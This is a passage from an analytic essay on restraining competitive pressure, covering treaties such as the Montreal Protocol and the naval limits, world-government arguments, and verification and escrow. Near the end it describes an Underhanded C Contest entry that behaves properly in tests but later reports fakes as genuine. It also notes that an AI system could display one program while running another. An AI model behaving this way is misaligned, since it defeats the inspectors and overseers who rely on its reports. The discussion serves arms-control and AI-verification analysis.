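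The fishermen also gave up less than Hardin's herdsmen would have had to, because they agreed on who would fish where but set no limit on the catch. The records end in 1985. Dietz and Ostrom (2002) write in *The Drama of the Commons* that Hardin's logic "seems inexorable" but depends on assumptions about people's motives, their rules and the resource. Alanya shows that those assumptions can fail in a town where everybody knows everybody. The Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* treats it as an open question how far ideas from small, tight-knit communities apply to the open ocean.

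### The phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later agreed to stop production almost entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

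A company that kept selling CFCs could have undercut rivals that switched to more expensive replacements. But the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join it, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, also expected to sell the substitutes. These conditions removed much of the gain from defecting.

Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Detection took about six years, but it did not depend on anyone reporting honestly, because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, where it can be measured.

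Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production had gone on growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. That probably overstates what the Montreal Protocol prevented, because people would have noticed the damage and acted before then. The case still shows that the restraint mattered, and that a global agreement can last for decades when good substitutes exist.

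### Nuclear weapons since Kennedy's forecast

At a news conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, notes that Kennedy also mentioned the possibility of 25 in the 1970s. If we count Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and India, which tested a device in 1974, there were probably six nuclear powers in 1970 and seven in 1975, and there are nine now.

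People often cite Kennedy's forecast as a failed prediction, but he began it with "unless we are successful". According to the Medford Mail Tribune (1963), he was explaining why he kept trying to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests after repeated failures. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. So we can't tell how accurate his forecast was for a world without agreements, and his own efforts may have helped prevent what he predicted.

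A state that builds nuclear weapons can gain security and status, but it needs rare materials and large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Sandberg thinks control over those materials and political pressure did more than legal restrictions to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Many states also had a nuclear-armed ally as a substitute for weapons of their own.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states pursued or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s but formally gave up in 1968. Harrison attributes this to the cost, doubts that a small arsenal would deter anyone, and growing public opposition. He estimates that protest made this outcome 1 to 15 percentage points more likely. Kazakhstan inherited a large arsenal when the Soviet Union collapsed.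 Its president suggested in 1992 that it might keep the weapons for a while, but the country had given them up by 1995, with American money and technical help.

The states that already had large arsenals have shown less restraint. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the nine nuclear powers had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, far below the peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s. But the number in military stockpiles, about 9,745, was roughly 130 higher than a year earlier, and all nine states are modernising their weapons. DW (2026) reports that nuclear policy has also changed drastically in Finland and Sweden since Russia invaded Ukraine and the two countries joined NATO. Restraint has therefore slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for six decades, but the most powerful states still have them.

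### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It has nearly 190 members but no inspectors to check that they comply.

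The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that did civilian research as a cover for weapons work, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

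Biological weapons are much easier to hide than nuclear ones, because a laboratory that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment. This overlap also makes it hard for a government with no biological weapons program to prove that it has none. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who defected, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same work.

The convention did not stop the Soviet programme and probably did not change US policy either, since Nixon had already decided to end the US programme. Its main effect may have been on other countries. Sandberg thinks a strong taboo has limited the spread of these weapons despite the lack of enforcement.

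But the case also counts against the claim that whoever holds back alone must lose. For about 20 years the United States did without a weapon that its main rival was developing, and the Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage. The United States could take this risk because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The risk would have been greater for a country without them.

### The naval limits of 1922 to 1936

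After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned to build more and larger battleships. Japan's navy was taking nearly a third of the government's budget. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the three countries agreed with France and Italy to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit their fleets. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

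A battleship is hard to hide because it takes several years to build in a large shipyard. Some designers cheated a little by making ships heavier than they declared, but it was easier to build other kinds of ships. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies competed in cruisers until three of them agreed in London in 1930 to limit those too.

The Washington treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and a member that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. In the bakery game, a last week that both owners know about can destroy cooperation long before that week arrives. The treaty's notice period did not prevent cooperation from breaking down, but it gave the other members time to prepare. In 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty would have allowed.

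The limits lasted almost 15 years and saved a lot of money. Some of the ships might never have been built anyway, because the American Congress was reluctant to pay for them and the Depression would later have cut budgets. The treaties did not settle the rivalry between Japan and the United States, which were at war five years after the limits expired. The rivals restrained a major weapon while they still thought the terms suited them.

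### Human cloning and edited embryos

In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has shown that they have produced one. Sandberg thinks the restriction worked simply because very few people want a clone. Cloning was also dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts. No company or state fell behind because it refused to clone people.

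Editing the genes of embryos, which also changes the genes of later generations, could attract more people, because parents might use it to prevent disease and perhaps one day to have taller or cleverer children. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

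The equipment fits in an ordinary laboratory, and the world learned about the twins largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition. A more discreet scientist might have escaped notice. But most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by having a clinic test several embryos and implant a healthy one. The technique also remains unsafe, so many doctors would have held back even without a law. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced research aimed at making it safe enough to use. If they succeed, the prohibition will be much harder to maintain than it has been so far.

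### Comparing the cases

| Case | Gain from defecting | Detection | Substitutes | Actors | How long it lasted | Probably without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanya fishery | A better site for a day | Immediate | Other sites and other gear | About 100 fishermen | At least until 1985 | More fights over sites |
| CFCs | Lower costs | Reliable but slow | Good ones within years | 24 countries, later all | Since 1987, with some cheating | Much greater ozone loss |
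| Spread of nuclear weapons | Security and status | Fairly easy | A nuclear-armed ally | 31 to 38 programmes | Since the 1960s, with exceptions | More nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | A hidden weapon | Very hard | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | Nearly 190 states | The Soviet Union never complied | No change in the US, perhaps more programmes elsewhere |
| Battleships | A stronger fleet | Easy | Cruisers, carriers, submarines | Five navies | Almost 15 years | A costlier race |
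| Human cloning | Very little | Hard | Other fertility treatment | Many clinics | Since 1997 | Perhaps a few attempts |
| Heritable gene editing | Healthier or "enhanced" children | Hard | Embryo testing | Many clinics | Known breach in 2018 | More attempts |

Sandberg looked at a wider range of bans, including failed attempts to control recreational drugs, file sharing and encryption. He found that bans tend to work when the technology needs large and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. The American law against online gambling worked fairly well because it stopped banks and card companies from processing the payments. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private and have strong reasons to do so.

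The table broadly fits this pattern. The clearest failure involved a weapon that a state could hide. The number of actors seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since nearly 200 countries gave up CFCs while one of the two superpowers broke the ban on biological weapons. But the cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed.

### Valuable technologies that people left alone

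People sometimes hold back even without a treaty. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint is common and that economic forces are weaker than people think. She lists technologies that people have developed much more slowly than they could have, for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and the genetic modification of people. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed half a million people a year worldwide.

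She also gives examples of progress that was slow even though nobody opposed it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay is good evidence that a large benefit does not automatically make people act, but not that they can choose to hold back, because nobody had decided to leave penicillin alone.

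Grace thinks that people who worry about AI tend to assume that any incentive to build something, however weak, guarantees that somebody soon will. She also uses a broad idea of coordination, in which the whole world "coordinates" on not eating sand because hardly anyone gains by eating it. She thinks people might avoid building a dangerous AI system for the same reason, if they understood that it would destroy them too. That may be true, but then they would not have a collective action problem. The difficult cases arise when the makers disagree about the danger or expect the harm to fall mostly on others.

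Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, replied to Grace that her ways of slowing AI differed in kind and that some weren't really about slowing it down. Her historical examples vary just as much, and have little in common except that something useful arrived late. They include a regulator who delays a vaccine, a government that closes its reactors and a scientist who overlooks a mould.

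AI Impacts has tried to be stricter. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case counts only if some actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three candidates, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them:

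- Geoengineering, in this case spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.
- Nuclear power could save some countries tens of billions of dollars a year. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
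- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines already had approval.

Explanations for the restraint include public disapproval, the influence of a few scientists and the incentives of regulators, who get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Engineers usually learn to build things more cheaply by building more of them, so fewer nuclear plants meant less learning, and nuclear power stayed expensive.

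AI Impacts itself raises the main doubt, which is whether anyone was really tempted. A vaccine company would not have earned most of the money that society would have saved if the pandemic had ended sooner. A reader of *What we've learned so far from our Technological Temptations project* also objected to the claim about how much time the trials would have saved. The doubt is weaker for geoengineering. Even with the lowest estimate of the benefits and the highest estimate of the cost, a country would gain if it received just over 1 per cent of the benefits. But the benefits given in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* are for the middle of this century, so it is hardly surprising that no country has acted yet, and the temptation will grow as the planet warms.

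Heninger adds in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread once people have the designs and can see the benefits. This helps explain why a few protesters could stop early experiments in geoengineering, while six decades of diplomacy have only slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. A commenter replied that AI is harder to restrain than nuclear power because companies can realise the gains sooner. A developer can train and release a system within a year, whereas a power station takes far longer to pay for itself.

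### What distorts the evidence

Maas argues that we underestimate how often restraint has succeeded. People remember the weapons that states built, but few have heard of the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or of the radioactive dust that three countries considered as a weapon and then abandoned. Even when historians find such a case, they may assume that the state dropped the idea only because it would never have worked.

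That assumption is sometimes correct, though, and people who hope for restraint can make the opposite mistake. Verfassungsblog also lists the early electric car, which it says lost to petrol partly because drivers thought petrol cars were more masculine. The weakness of early batteries is a simpler explanation. Governments agreed in 1977 not to use the weather as a weapon, but, as Sandberg notes, nobody has found a militarily useful way to change it, so they gave up nothing that worked.

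Hidden violations distort the evidence in the other direction. A historian who assessed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1985 might well have recorded the Soviet Union as compliant when it was secretly violating the treaty. A clean record should reassure us more when we would be more likely to discover a violation. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent suspicion that a state is cheating. If we would catch 95 per cent of cheats and have not caught this state, the suspicion should drop to about 1 per cent. If we would catch only half of them, it should drop only to about 11 per cent. A clean record is therefore strong evidence of compliance with limits on battleships, which are hard to hide, but very weak evidence of compliance with a ban on biological weapons.

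Delay is also easy to mistake for prevention. In 1930 the naval limits looked like a success, and governments were extending them to more kinds of ship, but seven years later the limits were gone. The opposite mistake is to dismiss every delay as a failure. Sandberg puts Canada's ban on margarine among the less successful attempts at control, although the law lasted from 1886 to 1949. Saying "CFC restraint has lasted since 1987" avoids both mistakes because it leaves open what will happen next.

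### What the cases can and cannot support

The claim that restraint never works is false. The world has nearly eliminated CFCs, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared, although in both cases some actors could have gained by defecting. Even the naval treaties, which eventually failed, for more than a decade stopped five rivals from building most of the battleships they had planned.

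A narrower version of the claim is still consistent with these cases, because none of them shows all the leading rivals permanently giving up a technology that offered a decisive advantage and had no substitute. The superpowers kept their nuclear weapons. The United States gave up biological weapons, but it had a more powerful deterrent. Anyone who expects rivals to renounce such a technology permanently has to argue that they can do something new. That is possible, but we can't estimate its probability from these cases, because they are a selection of interesting, well-documented examples, not a random sample.

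These cases are even weaker evidence about the very long run. Assadi points out that some political constitutions and features of world religions have lasted a long time without any obvious competitive advantage, so choices can shape events for centuries. But a 300-year record without a breakdown is still consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a 1 per cent chance of failure each year. At that rate, the chance of surviving another thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. An arrangement would need an annual risk below about 0.7 in a million to have an even chance of lasting a million years, and no human institution is old enough to demonstrate a risk that low.

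Past failures are an equally poor guide to such periods, since the shoguns could not have used satellites to detect cheating or set up a world authority to punish it. Sandberg discusses a more general argument, Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually gain every important basic capability unless research and development effectively stop. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't show that people will use those capabilities. People have known how to make CFCs for about a century, but for most of the past 30 years they have made very few.

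## Comparing the conditions that could stop competitive pressure

Later generations may have satellites and a world authority, which the shoguns lacked. Assadi groups the arrangements that could stop competitive pressure into three types. A world government, with a monopoly on legitimate force worldwide, could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but lead to outcomes almost nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same by agreement. A strong defensive advantage, which makes it much easier to keep what one has than to take it from others, would let each group live as it liked and ignore its rivals.

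In the bakery example, the corresponding conditions are the council's fine, a pact between the owners, and customers so loyal that an owner can ignore her rival. In a town with none of these, both bakeries will probably open.

### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi turns the three conditions into a calculation. Let G stand for a world government, C for strong coordination and D for a strong defensive advantage, and read the upright bar as "given":

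P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C | no G) × P(no D | no G and no C)

He gives no probabilities, so the figures here are only examples. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that no world government will form. If none does, she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that strong coordination will be missing too, and if both are missing, a 70 per cent chance that defence will have no strong advantage. She should then put the chance of an evolutionary future at 29 per cent or more, since 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.294. The chance could be higher because the conditions only make choice possible. A world government might leave competition alone, or it might break up after a million years, a tiny part of the time the earth will support life.

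To bring the result down to about 5 per cent, she would need a figure of about 0.36 at each step, since 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36 is 0.047. Assadi concludes that nobody can be very confident that humanity will choose its future without being very confident that at least one of the conditions will exist. That is true of the three together, but at each step a fairly modest 64 per cent confidence that the condition will exist is enough.

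Such confidence is harder to justify at the later steps, because the earlier failures are evidence that the world is unfavourable to restraint. Suppose the world is equally likely to be favourable, with each condition having a 10 per cent chance of being absent, or unfavourable, with each having a 62 per cent chance. Each condition then has a 36 per cent chance of being absent overall, but the chance that all three are absent is half of (0.1³ + 0.62³), or about 12 per cent. Cubing 0.36 would give about 5 per cent, less than half the right answer.

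The calculation also assumes that people are still in charge when the competition plays out. If there is a 20 per cent chance that humanity first dies out or loses control to AI systems, the 29 per cent falls to about 24 per cent.

### Whether the list is complete

The product, 29 per cent, is a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future only if a world without any of the three conditions is certain to have one. Assadi finds it difficult to see how such a world could avoid it, but that is not proof. If such a world had a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it in some other way, the 29 per cent would fall to about 21.

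Three other conditions would not require a government, an agreement or strong defenses. By luck, competition might reward what people would have chosen anyway. It might also stay too weak to matter if people keep enough slack. Or, as Christiano suggested, patient people might keep their share of the world's resources without anyone's protection.

Assadi counts shared goals as an aid to coordination rather than a separate condition, because people who all want the same thing have no collective action problem to solve. He gives three reasons why goals might converge. Many political disagreements may really be about facts, which better social science could settle. If moral questions have objective answers, people may discover them as they discovered the laws of physics. Even without objective answers, people who reflect carefully on their own values may still come to agree. All three reasons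 are speculative, and the last might fail because people reflect in different ways.

The categories also overlap. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789), and a worldwide confederation would raise the same doubt. The overlap doesn't affect the calculation as long as nobody counts the confederation twice. The list seems to include nearly every way to hold competition back on purpose, but it seems much less complete as a list of ways the future could turn out well.

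### Whether states must compete without a common authority

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known reason to think that rivalry between states will last as long as they have no government above them. Scholars of international politics call this situation anarchy, though they don't mean chaos. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz argued that "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them". In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he gave anarchy a larger role in his explanation, arguing that states without a protector have to rely on self-help and that those that neglect their security suffer for it.

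Alexander Wendt disagreed in *Anarchy is What States Make of it* (1992). He accepted that states were competing, but argued that anarchy allowed this without causing it. In his view, self-help is an institution that states created by the way they treated each other, and they could create a different one. American military power means one thing to Canada and another to Cuba, although both are weak neighbours. British missiles did not frighten Americans the way Soviet missiles did. This difference depends on what each side has learned to expect from the other rather than on the number of missiles.

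Fiammenghi (2018) defends Waltz in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, an article that borrows Wendt's title. Fiammenghi reads Waltz as claiming only that the system stays competitive unless all states, or almost all, become permanently peaceful, and not as assuming that all states are selfish. A peaceful state with an aggressive neighbour may have to arm, or ally itself with a third state whose ideology it detests. It then behaves much as a selfish state would, whatever its own values are.

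This makes Waltz's claim more modest but harder to reject. Wendt shows that states can live in peace under anarchy, as the United States and Canada do. But a lasting peace has to survive every change of government in every powerful state. If ten powerful states each had an independent 95 per cent chance of staying peaceful for a century, the chance that all ten would is about 60 per cent. Over ten centuries at the same odds, it is about 0.6 per cent. The peaceful majority might contain one aggressor, but they would need to coordinate, which brings back the problem of how independent states can rely on each other.

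### Wendt's inevitable world state

Eleven years later, in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt argued that anarchy among states would lead to its own end. He predicted a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence and guessed that it would emerge within 100 to 200 years.

He relies on two forces. The first is a desire for recognition, by which he means that people and groups want others to accept them as independent, with rights of their own. They will sometimes die for it. The second is military technology, which rivals in anarchy keep improving, so that wars become steadily more destructive. Together these forces push the world through five stages, and he thinks that only the last is stable:

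1. In a system of states, governments treat each other as enemies with no rights. They wear each other out preparing for war until they accept each other's existence or one conquers the other.
2. In a society of states, they respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. These wars cost more and more, and people object to dying in them.
3. In a world society, states settle their disputes peacefully, but nobody has a duty to help the victim if one of them turns aggressive.
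4. Under collective security, they all defend each other, but any of them can leave and rearm.
5. In a world state, a common authority enforces everyone's rights, including those of individuals against foreign governments.

The great powers have the least reason to take the last step to a world state. Wendt answers that destructive weapons will spread to small states and other groups, and that weaker states will combine into new great powers. A superpower that refuses to share authority will therefore face growing threats. He also thinks an empire could not permanently take the place of a world state, because conquered peoples would keep struggling for recognition. He argues that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, their subjects would eventually have broken away or won equal rights.

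Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable does badly by the tests that apply to other inevitability claims. He allows the world to skip stages or slide back, and insists only that it will later catch up. He also says that his argument doesn't depend on the date he gives. A critic could therefore point to two centuries of failure without refuting him. Wendt accepts that human agency matters along every path, but Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that he both neglects agency and relies on it. Shannon would rather discuss the conditions under which a world state could come about.

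Nuclear weapons have also made war between great powers enormously destructive without leading to a world state. For eight decades, those powers have mainly deterred each other and kept their sovereignty. Wendt would call this unstable in the long run. It may be, but the growing destructiveness that is meant to bring about a world state could instead prevent it, because deterrence could end in a war that leaves nobody able to build one. If such a war had a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year, the world would have only a 47 per cent chance of avoiding it for 150 years.

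A world state would not necessarily end the competition that worries Assadi. National governments already have a monopoly on legitimate force within their borders, yet firms there compete fiercely. If a world state only kept the peace, competition among companies or digital minds could still drive an evolutionary future.

### Stewart's claim about evolution

Biology offers another argument that points towards a single world organisation. Simple cells combined into complex cells, complex cells combined into animals, and some animals formed societies. Human groups grew from bands into tribes, kingdoms and nation states. Stewart (2019) argues in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* that selection drove this trend, because larger cooperative groups can divide up work and command more resources.

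Free riders should ruin such groups, as they ruin the ten-player game. Stewart's answer is management, which he defines as any process that can reward members who cooperate and suppress those who don't. A company pays productive employees and dismisses idle ones. Insects in a colony inherit tendencies to feed cooperators and punish cheats, even though nobody is in charge. Once management works, members benefit themselves by helping the group.

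Stewart concludes that people will have to build a world government intentionally, because it will not evolve as bodies and nations did. Selection favoured well-managed groups because they competed with badly managed ones, but the earth has room for only one global organisation, so there will be no population of them for selection to work on. He thinks that if people fail to build it, humanity will be a failed evolutionary experiment.

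Stewart's argument is better than simple extrapolation because he identifies what drove the trend and where that driver stops working. Assadi mentions the same trend and adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world and no organism has ever contained all of life. Stewart's other conclusion, that humanity must follow the trend to survive indefinitely, is too strong. Bacteria have lasted for billions of years, most of them without joining anything larger. Stewart replies that human-run organisations are now absorbing them, but that does not show that they needed to be absorbed to survive.

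### How a world government could arise

Governments could gradually give up power to a common body. Assadi reports Robin Hanson's suggestion that national elites are merging into one global elite, which may explain why so many countries have similar rules on human cloning. But existing international bodies have weak tools. The International Atomic Energy Agency can provide or withhold help with civilian nuclear power, but it cannot send troops. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), some scholars who take world government seriously would prefer a much looser system than a formal state. A looser system would threaten people's freedom less, but it might be unable to stop a determined defector.

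A world government might come from a movement that does not exist yet. An observer in AD 600 who wondered whether one state would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would have looked at the Persian and Byzantine empires and failed to foresee the rise of Islam a few decades later.

Conquest is the other possibility. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1 per cent of the world's output to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to perhaps 95. That estimate is too high. Britain's output grew about 17 times relative to the rest of the world's, and the same growth would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76. Reaching 95 would require a change about six times as large. AI systems that improve themselves might produce such a change, though several countries might get them at nearly the same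 time. The conqueror would also have to overcome nuclear weapons. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery that can hit Seoul.

### Tyranny and permanent error

A world government strong enough to stop unwanted competition would also be strong enough to oppress everyone. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers a global totalitarian state the worst case for human freedom. Past tyrannies had neighbours, so their subjects could flee or hear that life was better elsewhere, and their rulers had to keep up with foreign economies and armies. A global tyranny could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation might even help it survive, since rulers can more easily forbid all change than work out which changes threaten them.

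Wendt answers an older version of this worry, from Immanuel Kant. He argues that a despotic world state would not last, because its subjects would keep demanding equality. He also thinks that sovereign states are already despotic towards outsiders, since a powerful country can kill foreign civilians without answering to them. That is a fair complaint about the present, but it does not answer Caplan's point about permanence. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A ruler with obedient machines for police and soldiers would depend much less on people's cooperation, so the demand for equality might go unmet for a very long time.

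A well-meaning world government could also get stuck with a mistake. Suppose a policy that looks sensible has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous in a given country. If ten countries decided independently, the chance of disaster in all of them would be about 1 in 10 million. If a world government decided for everyone and the result were the same everywhere, that chance would be 1 in 5. Real countries copy each other, so the actual difference is smaller, but with several governments, people can at least look to other countries for a better policy.

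Hanson also worries that a world government would decay. Organisms age, and software, legal systems and firms tend to get worse over time. Competition replaces those that have decayed, but nothing would replace a world government. Its designers could leave most decisions to regions and let them experiment. Stewart wants it to restrict its members only as much as needed to keep their interests in line with everyone else's. The restrictions needed would depend on the threat. A ban on large weapons factories leaves people a lot of freedom, while a ban on something they could build at home might require constant surveillance.

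### Why rational rivals fail to agree

Coordination would avoid putting everyone under one authority. Communities such as those Ostrom studied coordinated without a state, but rivals who would all gain from an agreement often fail to reach one. James Fearon examined war, the most destructive failure of this kind, in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995).

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The first can expect 60 − 10, or 50, from fighting, and the second can expect 40 − 10, or 30. Any peaceful division that gives the first country between 50 and 70 is therefore at least as good for both as a war. Because war destroys things, such a division should normally exist, so we need to explain why rational governments would ever fail to agree on one. Fearon's two main explanations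 are private information and commitment problems.

Private information can leave no deal that both sides will accept. If the first country has a secret weapon and puts its chances of winning at 85 per cent, it will demand at least 75. The second, which doesn't know about the weapon, will still offer no more than 70. The first could tell the second about the weapon, but a country without one would gain by making the same claim, so the second has little reason to believe it. Proof may also be dangerous. The United States could show a rival where its nuclear forces are to convince it that they would survive a surprise attack, but the rival might then be able to destroy them.

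A commitment problem can arise even when both sides know everything. Suppose they agree to split the territory 60 to 40, and the extra land raises the first country's chance of winning a war to 80 per cent. The second could then expect only 10 from fighting, so the first could force the second's share down to about 10. If the second foresees this, it may prefer to fight at once, when it can expect 30. Both sides would be better off if the first country could bind itself to stop at 60, but it has no way to do so.

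Both obstacles also apply outside war. Firms that want to slow down together may not know how advanced their rivals are, and a firm that sincerely agrees to slow down today may find its lead too tempting to give up next year.

Assadi adds that leaders sometimes fail for less rational reasons. The First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Austria and Russia had understood what kind of war they were starting. Better analysis, perhaps from AI assistants, could prevent some such mistakes. Growing wealth could also help, because people who already have plenty value each extra dollar less and may be less willing to risk what they have, though a rich neighbour is also a more tempting target. The benefit depends on current human psychology. It would not hold for minds that wanted resources without limit, and selection might favour such minds.

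### Verification, escrow and enforcement machines

Verification solves the problem of private information by letting one side check what the other says. It has to reveal enough to settle the question without revealing anything an enemy could exploit. Assadi points to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a country might one day prove that it has at least 100 working missiles without disclosing where they are. But the proof concerns data, and somebody still has to make sure that the data describe real missiles. A leader's resolve is harder to measure. Reliable lie detectors would help, but today's are poor. Technology may also improve deception, and Assadi doesn't think anyone can be confident about whether verification will outpace it.

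For commitment problems, Jon Hovi and his colleagues proposed an escrow system in which countries joining a climate treaty would deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they broke the treaty. Escrow works better than a fine because a country that cheats does not have to agree to pay. If cheating would bring a country $10 billion and the others had a 50 per cent chance of catching it, the deposit would have to exceed $20 billion to deter cheating. Better verification would allow a smaller deposit. If detection were certain, anything above $10 billion would be enough.

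Escrow needs a holder that every party trusts. Cryptographic services can already hold money without a bank, though criminals are among their main users. A more basic limit is that no deposit will deter a country that expects cheating to give it power over everyone else, because it could then take the deposit back or stop caring about money. Escrow is therefore better suited to contests where cheating brings a moderate gain.

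Rivals could go further and build machines that enforce the agreement by themselves. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots the parties would design together. If a bot could shut down any factory that broke the limits, nobody would have to rely on a future government's promises. But each party would have to be sure the others had not hidden anything in the design.

The Underhanded C Contest shows how hard that could be. Entrants write a C program that looks innocent to expert readers but secretly does something else. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, on a scenario in which two states inspect the dismantling of each other's warheads. A detector measures an object and compares it with a genuine weapon. To protect secrets, its program reports only whether the two are similar enough. Entrants had to make the program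 behave properly during tests but later report fakes as genuine.

The winning program changed how many bytes of data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A state that used it could have taken credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Lennart Heim, a researcher who commented on Assadi's paper, thinks the trick might have failed in a language that allows mathematical proofs about what a program does. Even then, the parties could disagree about whether the property they had proved was the one they needed.

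A contest that rewards the best deception doesn't measure how often real inspectors would miss one. Inspectors would have more time and could use several detectors from different makers. But a machine that policed a whole treaty would need far more code than a program that compares two measurements, so there would be more places to hide something.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve the problem by showing each other their code and altering themselves so that they cannot break a promise. Assadi doubts this. Today's systems consist largely of numbers learned in training, and a system may learn little more about itself from reading those numbers than a person learns from a brain scan. A system could also display one program and run another, so other systems would still need a way to verify which program it was running.

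### When defence is strong enough

A group with a strong enough defence would not need to trust anybody. Robert Jervis explained part of the reason in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether the two look different. A state that builds a fortress does not alarm its neighbours, because it cannot use the fortress to invade them. But if states defend themselves with the same tanks they would use to invade, and whoever strikes first tends to win, even peaceful states have reason to arm and perhaps to attack.

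A modest defensive advantage can therefore calm an arms race. Assadi's condition is much harder to meet, because the group has to stay safe while rivals who adopt every competitive practice outgrow it. Suppose an attacker needs 100 times the defender's resources to succeed. If the two start level and the attacker grows one percentage point faster each year, it will reach that ratio in about 460 years. If it needs a million times the defender's resources, it will take about 1,380 years. A fixed advantage can protect a group permanently only if the rival stops pulling ahead before it reaches the required ratio, or if no amount of resources would let an attack succeed.

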